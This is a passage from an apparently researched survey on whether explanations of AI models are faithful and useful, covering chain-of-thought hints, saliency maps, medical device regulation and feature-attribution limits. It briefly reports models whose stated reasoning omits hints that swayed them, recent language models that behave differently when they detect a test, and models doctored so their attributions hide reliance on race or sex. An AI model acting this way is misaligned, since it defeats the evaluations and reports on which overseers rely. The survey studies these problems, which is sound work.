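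Zaman and Srivastava object to the test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead the model to examine option C more closely, and the text might then correctly report the considerations that decided the answer, making it incomplete but not false. Barez and colleagues accept that the test can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They add that the test can also understate the problem, since a text that acknowledges the hint may be wrong about everything else.

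Planted hints are also much simpler than most of the reasons behind a model's output. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. Attributing the mistake to the names would therefore have been a good explanation, because it would have predicted the effect of renaming them.

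Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of such experiments. The models became better at predicting whether a given edit would change their own output, even in kinds of cases absent from the training. Training them to write open explanations gave weaker, mixed results. This is discouraging for users, who need open explanations because they don't know which edit to ask about.

### Hints in pictures

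The side marker on a chest X-ray is a visual hint, and a model's explanation may be especially likely to leave out hints of this kind. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that the reasoning of vision-language models rarely mentioned subtle cues in images, but mentioned explicit cues in text more often.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, showed models pictures of coloured polygons and asked, for example, what colour the eight-sided one was. They then added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong answer, with or without a sentence that endorsed the same one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, on 50 pictures that it had got right without hints:

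| Misleading hint | Gave the hinted wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any hint |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the picture | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and sentence | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Someone who counted only the unmentioned errors would think the second condition was much safer, although the model made more mistakes. In 41 of the 49 errors, the explanation still left out the marks on the picture, usually because it mentioned only the sentence. On 40 of the pictures, asking the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any hints reduced the unmentioned errors from 6 to 0, but the model gave the wrong answer 39 times either way. Results varied between models, and polygons are very different from X-rays. Still, a radiologist who asks a model to disclose what influenced it shouldn't assume that a fuller answer comes with a better diagnosis.

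### What people do with the explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how such text affects people. (This is Sunnie Kim, not the Kim of TCAV.) They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses were at least partly an account of how it had reached the answer. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

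In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight hard factual questions with the help of "Theta", an invented language model that was right half the time. The team prepared Theta's responses in advance, with or without a paragraph of explanation and three links. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for the wrong answers when the team asked it why those answers were correct. The table shows how often people gave Theta's answer as their own.

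| Theta's response included | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased overreliance because they made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Studies have also found that saliency maps increase overreliance in some settings. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Even without either explanations or sources, people often accepted wrong answers because the team had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.

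Whether explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the model is right. With Theta right half the time, people who saw only explanations got 47.7% of questions right on average, and people who saw only sources got 52.6%. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time, and people did as well as before both on the questions it got right and on those it got wrong. They would then get 72.1% right with explanations, 69.2% with sources and 74.2% with both. But they would still be least likely to catch the model's rare mistakes when they saw only an explanation.

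Some explanations contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil more than two thirds of South America's population, but listed 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve questions had such contradictions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

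The experiment also suggests that a fluent explanation leaves many people with no wish to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a correct answer with no explanation or sources, 71.4% of people wrote down a question they would like to ask next. With an explanation, 28.2% did. Nobody could put their questions to Theta, so the study doesn't show whether a conversation would have exposed its mistakes.

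### When an unfaithful text is still useful

Defenders of verbal explanations can reply that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification is unfaithful, but a doctor can use it to check the diagnosis.

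The sources in the Theta experiment support this reply. The links came from Perplexity, a different product from the one that wrote the explanations, so nothing in the text can have been based on them. They still helped. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. However, more careful people may have been more likely to click, and 189 of the 308 never did. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every product.

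The reply works when the user can check the claims independently of the model and the claims, if true, are enough to support the answer. A programmer can run a piece of code, and a radiologist who reads that the lower left lung is cloudy can look at the film. She still has to judge whether the clouding means pneumonia, and she has to look before the text persuades her. Her check also covers only this patient. If the model relied on the side marker, its description of the lung could still be accurate for this film, and the developer would learn nothing about the fault.

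Letting a language model explain itself in words doesn't work when the user's question is about the model itself. A refused applicant who reads that her debts were too high can confirm that she owes £20,000, but not that the debt caused the refusal. To find that out, someone has to run the model again with a different debt amount.

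## The case for testing models instead of explaining them

Some researchers would use tests, such as running a model again on a changed input, for most of what people now want from explanations. Most of them write about medicine, and they want to know how often a model is right, for which patients and at which hospitals, and whether patients do better when doctors use it. If the results are good, they don't think a hospital also has to know why the model gave each output.

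Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, associates this position with the philosopher Alex John London, among others, and calls its reasoning a consistency argument. According to this argument, doctors should judge machine-learning models by the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions, many of which they accept without knowing how they work.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

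Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give paracetamol as another example and argue that people trust such drugs because of their clinical trials and the institutions that check the results. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, add that many physicians know little about the trials that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug. They prescribe it because they know the FDA approved it and other experts use it.

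Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. About nine out of ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually base their design on theories about the disease.

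A doctor's sense of what counts as a good reason may be unreliable. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London (2018) writes that professionals overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and underestimate statistical methods that often outperform them. If he is right, a doctor who overrules an accurate model because its reasons look odd will often make the decision worse.

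In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that the drug analogy is misleading. They note that only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because hospitals want someone present who understands how it can fail. They add that doctors' tolerance of ignorance about some drugs doesn't make ignorance desirable. To them, the low success rate of drug trials is a reason to explain models, and developers should use explanations to discard implausible ones before anyone pays for a trial.

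The analogy with drug trials is also weak because a tablet is the same in every hospital, even if the patients differ, while an X-ray classifier's input also varies with the local scanner's contrast and the side markers used there. One successful trial is therefore weaker evidence about the next hospital for a classifier than for a drug. But a developer can run a classifier on thousands of stored films from many hospitals without risk to any patient, so some of the missing evidence is easy to collect.

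### What an explanation of one case leaves open

Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but not for deciding whether to accept a single output. Their reason was that users usually can't tell whether an explanation makes sense and have to rely on intuition. For example, a map that highlights the lower lung doesn't show what the model found there.

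Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They also doubt that explanations help establish who is responsible for a mistake. An approximation of the model may mislead an investigator about the real cause, and a product that combines several models would require several partial explanations. They do not object to models that are interpretable by design, and they accept that researchers can use approximate explanations to form hypotheses, but they oppose regulators requiring explanations before a device can be sold.

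Such a condition would also need a definition. Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related terms are too poorly defined to serve as requirements, according to *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper.

Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection about single cases applies mainly to images, because each entry in a patient's record, unlike a pixel, has a clear meaning. If an explanation names body mass index and blood glucose as the main reasons for a prediction, a doctor can consider whether those reasons make sense for this patient and report the model if they don't. They are right to narrow the objection, but the doctor still needs the explanation to be faithful to the model.

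### What a second hospital reveals

The pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues built did worse in Indiana than at the hospitals where it was trained, and no saliency map could have shown by how much. But they couldn't tell from the drop alone what to fix, because different patients or different labelling could have caused it, so they needed another experiment to find the cause. Saliency maps can suggest which experiment to run, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues by highlighting side markers.

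Saliency maps are less helpful to a doctor reading a single X-ray. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that seven saliency methods all did worse than radiologists in a comparison on ten conditions visible in chest X-rays. Some of the errors may come from the models, since an accurate map of a classifier that relies on a side marker should highlight the marker and miss the disease. Either way, a doctor can't safely use the map to confirm a diagnosis. Yet some clinics already use saliency maps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

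A test at a second hospital is useful only if it measures the right things. The model that Chapagai and colleagues tested at Stanford kept most of its AUC but missed almost every case of fluid in the lungs. A team that looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the model was safe to use there.

Results for subgroups can reveal what an average hides. Take an invented classifier that catches 90% of collapsed lungs when the patient already has a chest drain and 40% when there is no drain:

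| Where the classifier is used | Patients with a drain | Collapsed lungs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Test hospital | 80% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% |
| Emergency department | 10% | 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45% |

The developer could predict the second result from the first hospital's films by counting patients with and without drains separately. This doesn't require an explanation of the model's decisions, but someone has to think of separating the patients by whether they have drains.

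Supporters of testing therefore want more than a single score from one new hospital. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and developers could likewise name the specific decision a model is meant to support. They would test it for that decision on data from several places and look for situations in which it fails. Then they would run a trial comparing patients' health with and without the model, and keep checking its accuracy once hospitals use it.

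### What a test can miss

Nobody can test for every subgroup in advance, and many subgroups are too small for a perfect test result to rule out a serious weakness. Suppose a test set of 2,000 films includes ten of an unusual kind, and the model gets all ten right. A model that fails on 26% of such films would get all ten right about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. An explanation can point to a failure that nobody suspected, as when LIME showed that a classifier of newsgroup messages relied on the word "Posting".

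A model can also predict accurately on new records and still be unsafe to use. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than the general population. Hospitals typically sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. Testing the network on new records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its prediction. But if doctors had used the score to decide who could go home, they might have withheld the treatment that kept patients with asthma alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read, because they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

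A supporter of testing can reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal care, which was the outcome its data recorded. The mistake would have been to use it for a different decision without testing it for that purpose. This is correct in principle, but a trial would have had to put patients at risk to reveal what a doctor could see by reading the model.

The choice of what to predict can also hide a fault. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 on an algorithm that allocated healthcare resources using expected medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Such an algorithm could appear accurate when tested against spending records even if it misjudged who needed care.

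A model can also become less reliable after a hospital starts using it, for example if the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. Cinà and colleagues count this among the reasons why AI needs closer oversight than other interventions. Monitoring can reveal the problem, but only after doctors have established the true diagnosis for enough patients. Some recent language models are also harder to test because they behave differently when they detect a test.

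Models still need just as much testing. Cinà and colleagues argue that there is no need to choose between testing and explaining, and want thorough evaluation by default. Researchers who study explanation increasingly agree. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026), an editorial from that field, calls for validation at outside sites, studies that follow new patients, and attention to results for subgroups.

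### When a person wants a reason

An applicant who hears that the bank's model is right about 95% of applicants doesn't learn why the bank refused her. She can't tell whether the bank used a wrong figure for her debt, or what she could change before applying again.

Even the sceptics make an exception for some decisions about individuals. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and a model helps decide who gets one, Babic and colleagues would use a model that is interpretable by design, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients should know the rules beforehand.

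Babic, Cohen and Savulescu now propose that decisions should be justifiable rather than explainable. They ask only for the reasons that make a decision right, not the reasons that moved someone to make it. Similarly, an appeals court checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without investigating the judge's true motives. They also point out that understanding a rule doesn't make it fair. If an otherwise fair system for allocating organs reduced a patient's chances of getting one because the patient drove a red sports car, people who understood the system would trust it less.

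This is a good argument against treating an explanation as proof of fairness, but it doesn't give the applicant what she needs. Suppose the model refused her because she hadn't been in her job long, but the bank cites her high debt. The debt may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but she could pay it off, apply again and still be refused.

### What regulators of medical devices ask for

In 2021, the United States allowed medical devices to use models without explanations, in line with the sceptics' view, but often did not require clinical trials. Babic and colleagues reported that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved used black-box models. Most had come through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues wanted the FDA to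 demand more trials, at least for riskier devices.

The FDA has since described the evidence it would like to see in a 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, whose recommendations are not binding. According to *AI as health care*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft encourages developers to be open about a model's architecture, validate it across representative populations, address bias, and monitor its performance after release. Most of this is testing. The regulator can learn what kind of model a device uses from a description of its architecture, but not why the model flagged a particular film. The description also goes into the maker's submission to the FDA, so the doctors who use the device may not see it.

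The FDA has been slow to finish this guidance, which it placed on the B-list of its guidance agenda. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Guidance on changes to a model is further along. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the maker uses such a plan to describe in advance how it will modify the device and assess each modification. The plan covers changes the maker intends to make, but not a hospital's switch to a new scanner.

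Generative models, which produce text or other content, are harder to test because users can enter almost anything and may get different answers to similar questions. An FDA (2026) discussion paper published in August 2026 proposes assessing medical devices that use them somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The maker would first measure the device's clinical knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then confirm the results under realistic conditions. The second stage could range from running the device on old patient data to a full prospective study. One intermediate option is to run the device alongside normal care without letting its output affect patients.

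The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would bring devices to patients sooner, but it would weaken the drug analogy, since doctors trust an unexplained drug largely because it was tested in trials first. The FDA's paper sets no policy, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

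A hospital choosing between testing and explanation would often find little of either in published research. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* (2026), a systematic review, found that only a few studies had tested their models on data from other institutions, and that researchers who offered explanations seldom measured their quality. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8% of studies included any explanation, mostly Grad-CAM maps. Both reviews cover research papers rather than products on sale.

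## Whether explanations report what the model computes

A doctor who acts on an explanation needs it to be faithful to the model, but researchers can't check this directly, because the only complete account of a network's decision is the calculation itself, which people can't read. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods. A third of those papers used anecdotal evidence to judge their explanations. Researchers who want better evidence have to use substitutes for the true explanation.

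### Substitutes for the true explanation

One widely used substitute is a deletion test. If a map marks the pixels that mattered, removing them should quickly lower the model's score. Elisha and colleagues black out the map's highest-ranked pixels in steps of 10%, from 10% to 90%, and run the model at each step. The area under the resulting curve summarizes the map's performance in a single number. An insertion test does the reverse, revealing the highest-ranked pixels first.

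The score may fall only because the altered picture is unfamiliar to the network, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected. On a chest X-ray, a black patch also looks like air. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blurred the patches to reduce the problem, but acknowledge that different replacements give different measurements. Elisha and colleagues found the same trends with blur, noise and other replacements, so the choice may not always matter much.

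Deletion tests can also be circular. LIME and SHAP work by removing features and observing how the output changes. Rawal and colleagues point out that a test could be defined to remove features in a way that copies one of these methods exactly, which would give that method a perfect score.

Most of these tests also measure the score for only one class. Suppose blacking out the lower lung reduces the probability of pneumonia from 0.60 to 0.30 and that of a collapsed lung from 0.35 to 0.05. The drop for pneumonia improves the map's result on a deletion test. But the gap between the two diagnoses is 0.25 before and after, so the lower lung doesn't explain why the model preferred pneumonia. Elisha and colleagues therefore propose measuring the gap as well.

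*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter version, remove and retrain (ROAR), which trains the model again with and without the features that the explanation ranks highest. The new model has been trained on incomplete images, but it may work differently from the old one. A network retrained on films without side markers could identify the hospital from the rest of the film and lose little accuracy. The test would then suggest that the markers hadn't mattered, even if the original network had relied on them. ROAR also requires retraining the model, which an outside auditor can rarely do.

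Researchers can instead plant a feature and train a network that has to use it, as Kim and colleagues did with captions to test TCAV. They then know roughly what a correct explanation should contain. But planted features are usually large, separate and easy to name, so a method that finds a caption may still miss the grain that a particular scanner leaves in its images.

An easier substitute is to compare the map with an outline that a person has drawn around the object. This measures plausibility, so a map that faithfully shows a classifier relying on the side marker gets a low score.

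### The sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't require knowing the true explanation. They reasoned that a saliency map of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. If it doesn't, a developer can't use the map to find out what the network learned.

In the first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and redrew the map at each stage. Inception v3, a network trained on everyday photographs, took 17 stages. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, and tried randomising a single layer while leaving the others as trained.

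In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
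|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and broke into separate patches |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still marked |
| Integrated Gradients | Looked similar, signs changed | Outline still visible, signs changed |

Guided Backprop is a gradient map that discards negative slopes at each layer going back to the pixels, which makes the picture cleaner. Selvaraju and colleagues had combined it with Grad-CAM to get finer detail, and this combination, Guided Grad-CAM, failed too. The result for Grad-CAM alone was less clear than it appears in the table. On one measure of structural similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two failed methods did.

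With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had become random. The method multiplies the slopes by each pixel's difference from a black baseline, so the photograph remains visible in the map even when the slopes are random. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, lost all relation to the original almost immediately, and anyone who looked only at the map's brightness would miss the change in the signs.

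Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would outline the ribs and heart, and a radiologist could easily take that outline as a sign that the network had examined the anatomy.

### Objections to the sanity checks

A map can also be the same for the trained and untrained networks because it is correct for both. A picture of a digit contains nothing else, so the untrained network may respond to the digit too, and correct maps of both networks would then mark it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five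 classes. If that is the espresso, a correct map marks it and ignores the baboon.

The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both marked the espresso for the trained network, which was right about 77% of the time, and both photographs for an untrained one. Guided Backprop therefore does depend on the model in some tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the sanity checks to prefer the plain gradient, though their evidence is mainly example maps. Their finding also doesn't help a user whose map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, because even if the map is correct, the user can't learn from it what the training changed.

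Binder and colleagues object to using the sanity checks to rank methods. A map of pure noise would get the best possible score, because two random maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why the plain gradient does well. In deletion tests on 1,000 photographs, with networks that included DenseNet-121, Guided Backprop clearly beat both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of what the checks would suggest.

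They also explain why a faithful map shouldn't change completely. Randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact, and the places where those respond strongly will usually still dominate the result. Suppose two groups contain the same number of values, but the values in one are ten times as large. By the team's formula, random weights will make the smaller values contribute more to the next unit at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unaltered. When the team randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also stay similar to the original.

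Several members of this team had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that does badly in the randomisation test and well in deletion tests. Their point about noise still holds. They would keep the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the map reacts to the model at all, which seems the right use for it. Researchers still apply it to new designs. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares maps from a vision transformer before and after randomising its layers.

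### One attribution, two opposite models

Even a method that reacts to the model may leave a user's question unanswered. Take two invented models with a single feature x, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 0.5:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.25, and 1 − x from there on

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 (input) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

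Models f and g both go from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete, and x is the only feature, so both methods must attribute the whole 0.5 to x. But at the input, f increases with x and g decreases. If x is an applicant's income on some scale and the output is the probability of approval, a small pay rise would help her under f and hurt her under g, even though her income gets the same attribution in both.

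Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Suppose someone wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a little way from its current value, and answers by some rule that uses only the attributions. Call the rule's sensitivity its guaranteed rate of detecting a behaviour that is present, and its specificity the guaranteed rate of not reporting one that is absent. Then:

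specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination of sensitivity and specificity than guessing. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and always reporting the behaviour achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete and also linear. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
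- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The possible models include functions made of straight pieces that bend between the baseline and the input. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

The proof uses the region between the baseline and the input. A model's output can vary there in any way without changing the model's behaviour near the input, and each variation changes the attribution. Two models can therefore behave identically near the input and get any two attributions, or behave in opposite ways there and get the same one. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which isn't complete because it drops negative totals.

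The result is a worst case because the guarantee must hold for every model in the class. Attributions might be more reliable on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For a sample of features, they asked whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They answered both questions using rules based on the attributions, then checked the answers by running the model on changed inputs.

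SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method tested was close to guessing. The image questions concerned single pixels, while a radiologist looks at whole regions of a saliency map, so the result is weaker evidence against that use. It does count against using pixel values to decide exactly what to change.

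*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to separate features can't correctly represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are strongly correlated, which is another reason to ask about regions rather than single pixels.

### Questions that remain answerable

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. For other models with a gradient, the gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, but it may be wrong about larger changes. In the example, the slope at x = 0.5 is 1 for f and −1 for g, so the gradient distinguishes the two models, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP don't.

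For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and someone wants to detect any feature that can move the output by at least ε within a distance δ of the input. With n randomly chosen values of one feature, the chance of detecting it is:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows very fast with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that an auditor would need roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90% when testing whether ten watermark pixels together can change the output by 1%.

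DeGrave and colleagues needed far fewer runs because they were testing a particular change, swapping one side marker for another. A large jump in the score is enough to show that the model responds to the marker. If the score had not changed, they could have ruled out an effect only for the swaps they tried.

### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different answers for the same case. Rawal and colleagues show four explanations of one diabetes prediction. The gradient ranked a family-history score first, while SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all attributed a large share of the prediction to blood glucose. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, but LIME and Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes.

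Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial firms about disagreements between explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. Nearly all said they compare the top features, their order and their signs rather than their scores, which mean different things in different methods.

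The team turned these answers into six measures. Take two invented explanations of the same loan decision:

| Feature | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.30 (ranked 1st) | −0.22 (ranked 2nd) |
| Income | +0.20 (ranked 2nd) | +0.25 (ranked 1st) |
| Years in job | +0.10 (ranked 3rd) | −0.05 (ranked 3rd) |

For these top three features, the measures give:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
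|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features in both lists with the same rank and sign | 0/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | How similar the two orders are, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

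A firm could therefore report perfect agreement or none at all, depending on its choice of measure.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on arrest records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed more about loan applications, which had 20 features, than about arrest records, which had seven. For news articles, in which every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Disagreement was either similar for logistic regression and a neural network or stronger for the neural network.

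For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is not independent confirmation, because Lundberg and Lee built Kernel SHAP by changing LIME's settings, and both methods worked on whole patches of the photograph.

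Disagreement also doesn't prove that one of the methods is wrong. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Both pairs can be correct because the first measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while the second measures each input's share of the output. For a linear model with the term 2 × income, the gradient is 2 for every applicant, but the share from Integrated Gradients depends on the applicant's income.

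A data scientist who knows which question she is asking can use this to choose between methods, but few seem to. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

### Equally accurate models

The answer to the same question can also depend on the model. Rudin calls a set of models almost tied for best a Rashomon set. These models can make different predictions for the same person, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that an applicant has reason to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved her. They can also make the same prediction while relying on different features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that attributions for the same feature can have opposite signs in nearly equally accurate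 models, and that counterfactual advice from one model can fail for another.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore describes only the model from one training run. This is enough for a loan applicant if the bank uses that model, though the advice she gets may become useless when the bank retrains it. It's a more serious problem for a researcher who wants to learn about a disease from a network's attributions, because an equally good network might use different signs.

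If one of two equally accurate classifiers relies on side markers, a buyer choosing between them would want explanations to reveal it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) looks for such differences by comparing the top features of pairs of models that gave the same answer for the same input. It cautions that low overlap between these features isn't conclusive evidence that the models work differently.

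Rawal and colleagues argue that common quality measures can hide such differences. Suppose one model weights two features at 0.7 and 0.3, and another at 0.5 and 0.3. Measures that check only whether an explanation matches the ranks and signs of these weights will favour the same explanation for both models, although the first feature matters relatively more in the first model.

An alternative, AXE, checks whether the features an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output. For each case, AXE uses only those features to find the most similar other cases, then predicts that the model will give the output it gave for most of them. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions.

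A model's owner can alter it so that its attributions look harmless while it still bases its decisions on race or sex. In ten comparisons involving such models, on credit and crime data, the measure AXE always scored the true explanation above the false one. Two other measures, based on changing the features, were wrong in half of their comparisons. The explanations were artificial, each naming a single important feature, and the experiment used only tabular data.

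AXE uses only the model's outputs for existing cases, so it can't distinguish between models that use different shortcuts but give the same outputs. If one X-ray classifier relies on the side marker and another on the scanner's grain, and they give the same output for every film in the collection, AXE will score any given explanation the same for both. Telling them apart requires testing them on films outside the collection, such as one with the marker swapped.

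### Claims that hold up

Some claims are safe because they follow from how the method works. A developer can state what each cell of the grid added to the score in DenseNet-121's last step, or whether the score would rise or fall if a pixel became very slightly brighter. A bank can state what share SHAP assigns to an applicant's debt when it divides up the difference between her result and a stated baseline.

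Feature attributions support narrower claims than the ones people usually want to make. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That doesn't follow, since a feature can have an attribution of zero and still affect the output when it changes. For the same reason, a dark area on an X-ray's attribution map doesn't show that this part of the image had no effect on the network's output, and a positive attribution for income doesn't show that earning more would help.

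It takes an experiment to show that a model relies on a particular feature. If an explanation highlights the side marker on an X-ray, the developer has good reason to swap the marker and run the model again. A highlighted lung looks reassuring but needs testing too, and the developer has to change each possible cause separately to find out which one the network responded to.

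## Whether people judge better with an explanation

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people do something better. Researchers test this by comparing how well people do a task with and without the explanation. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies in which people used saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without maps.

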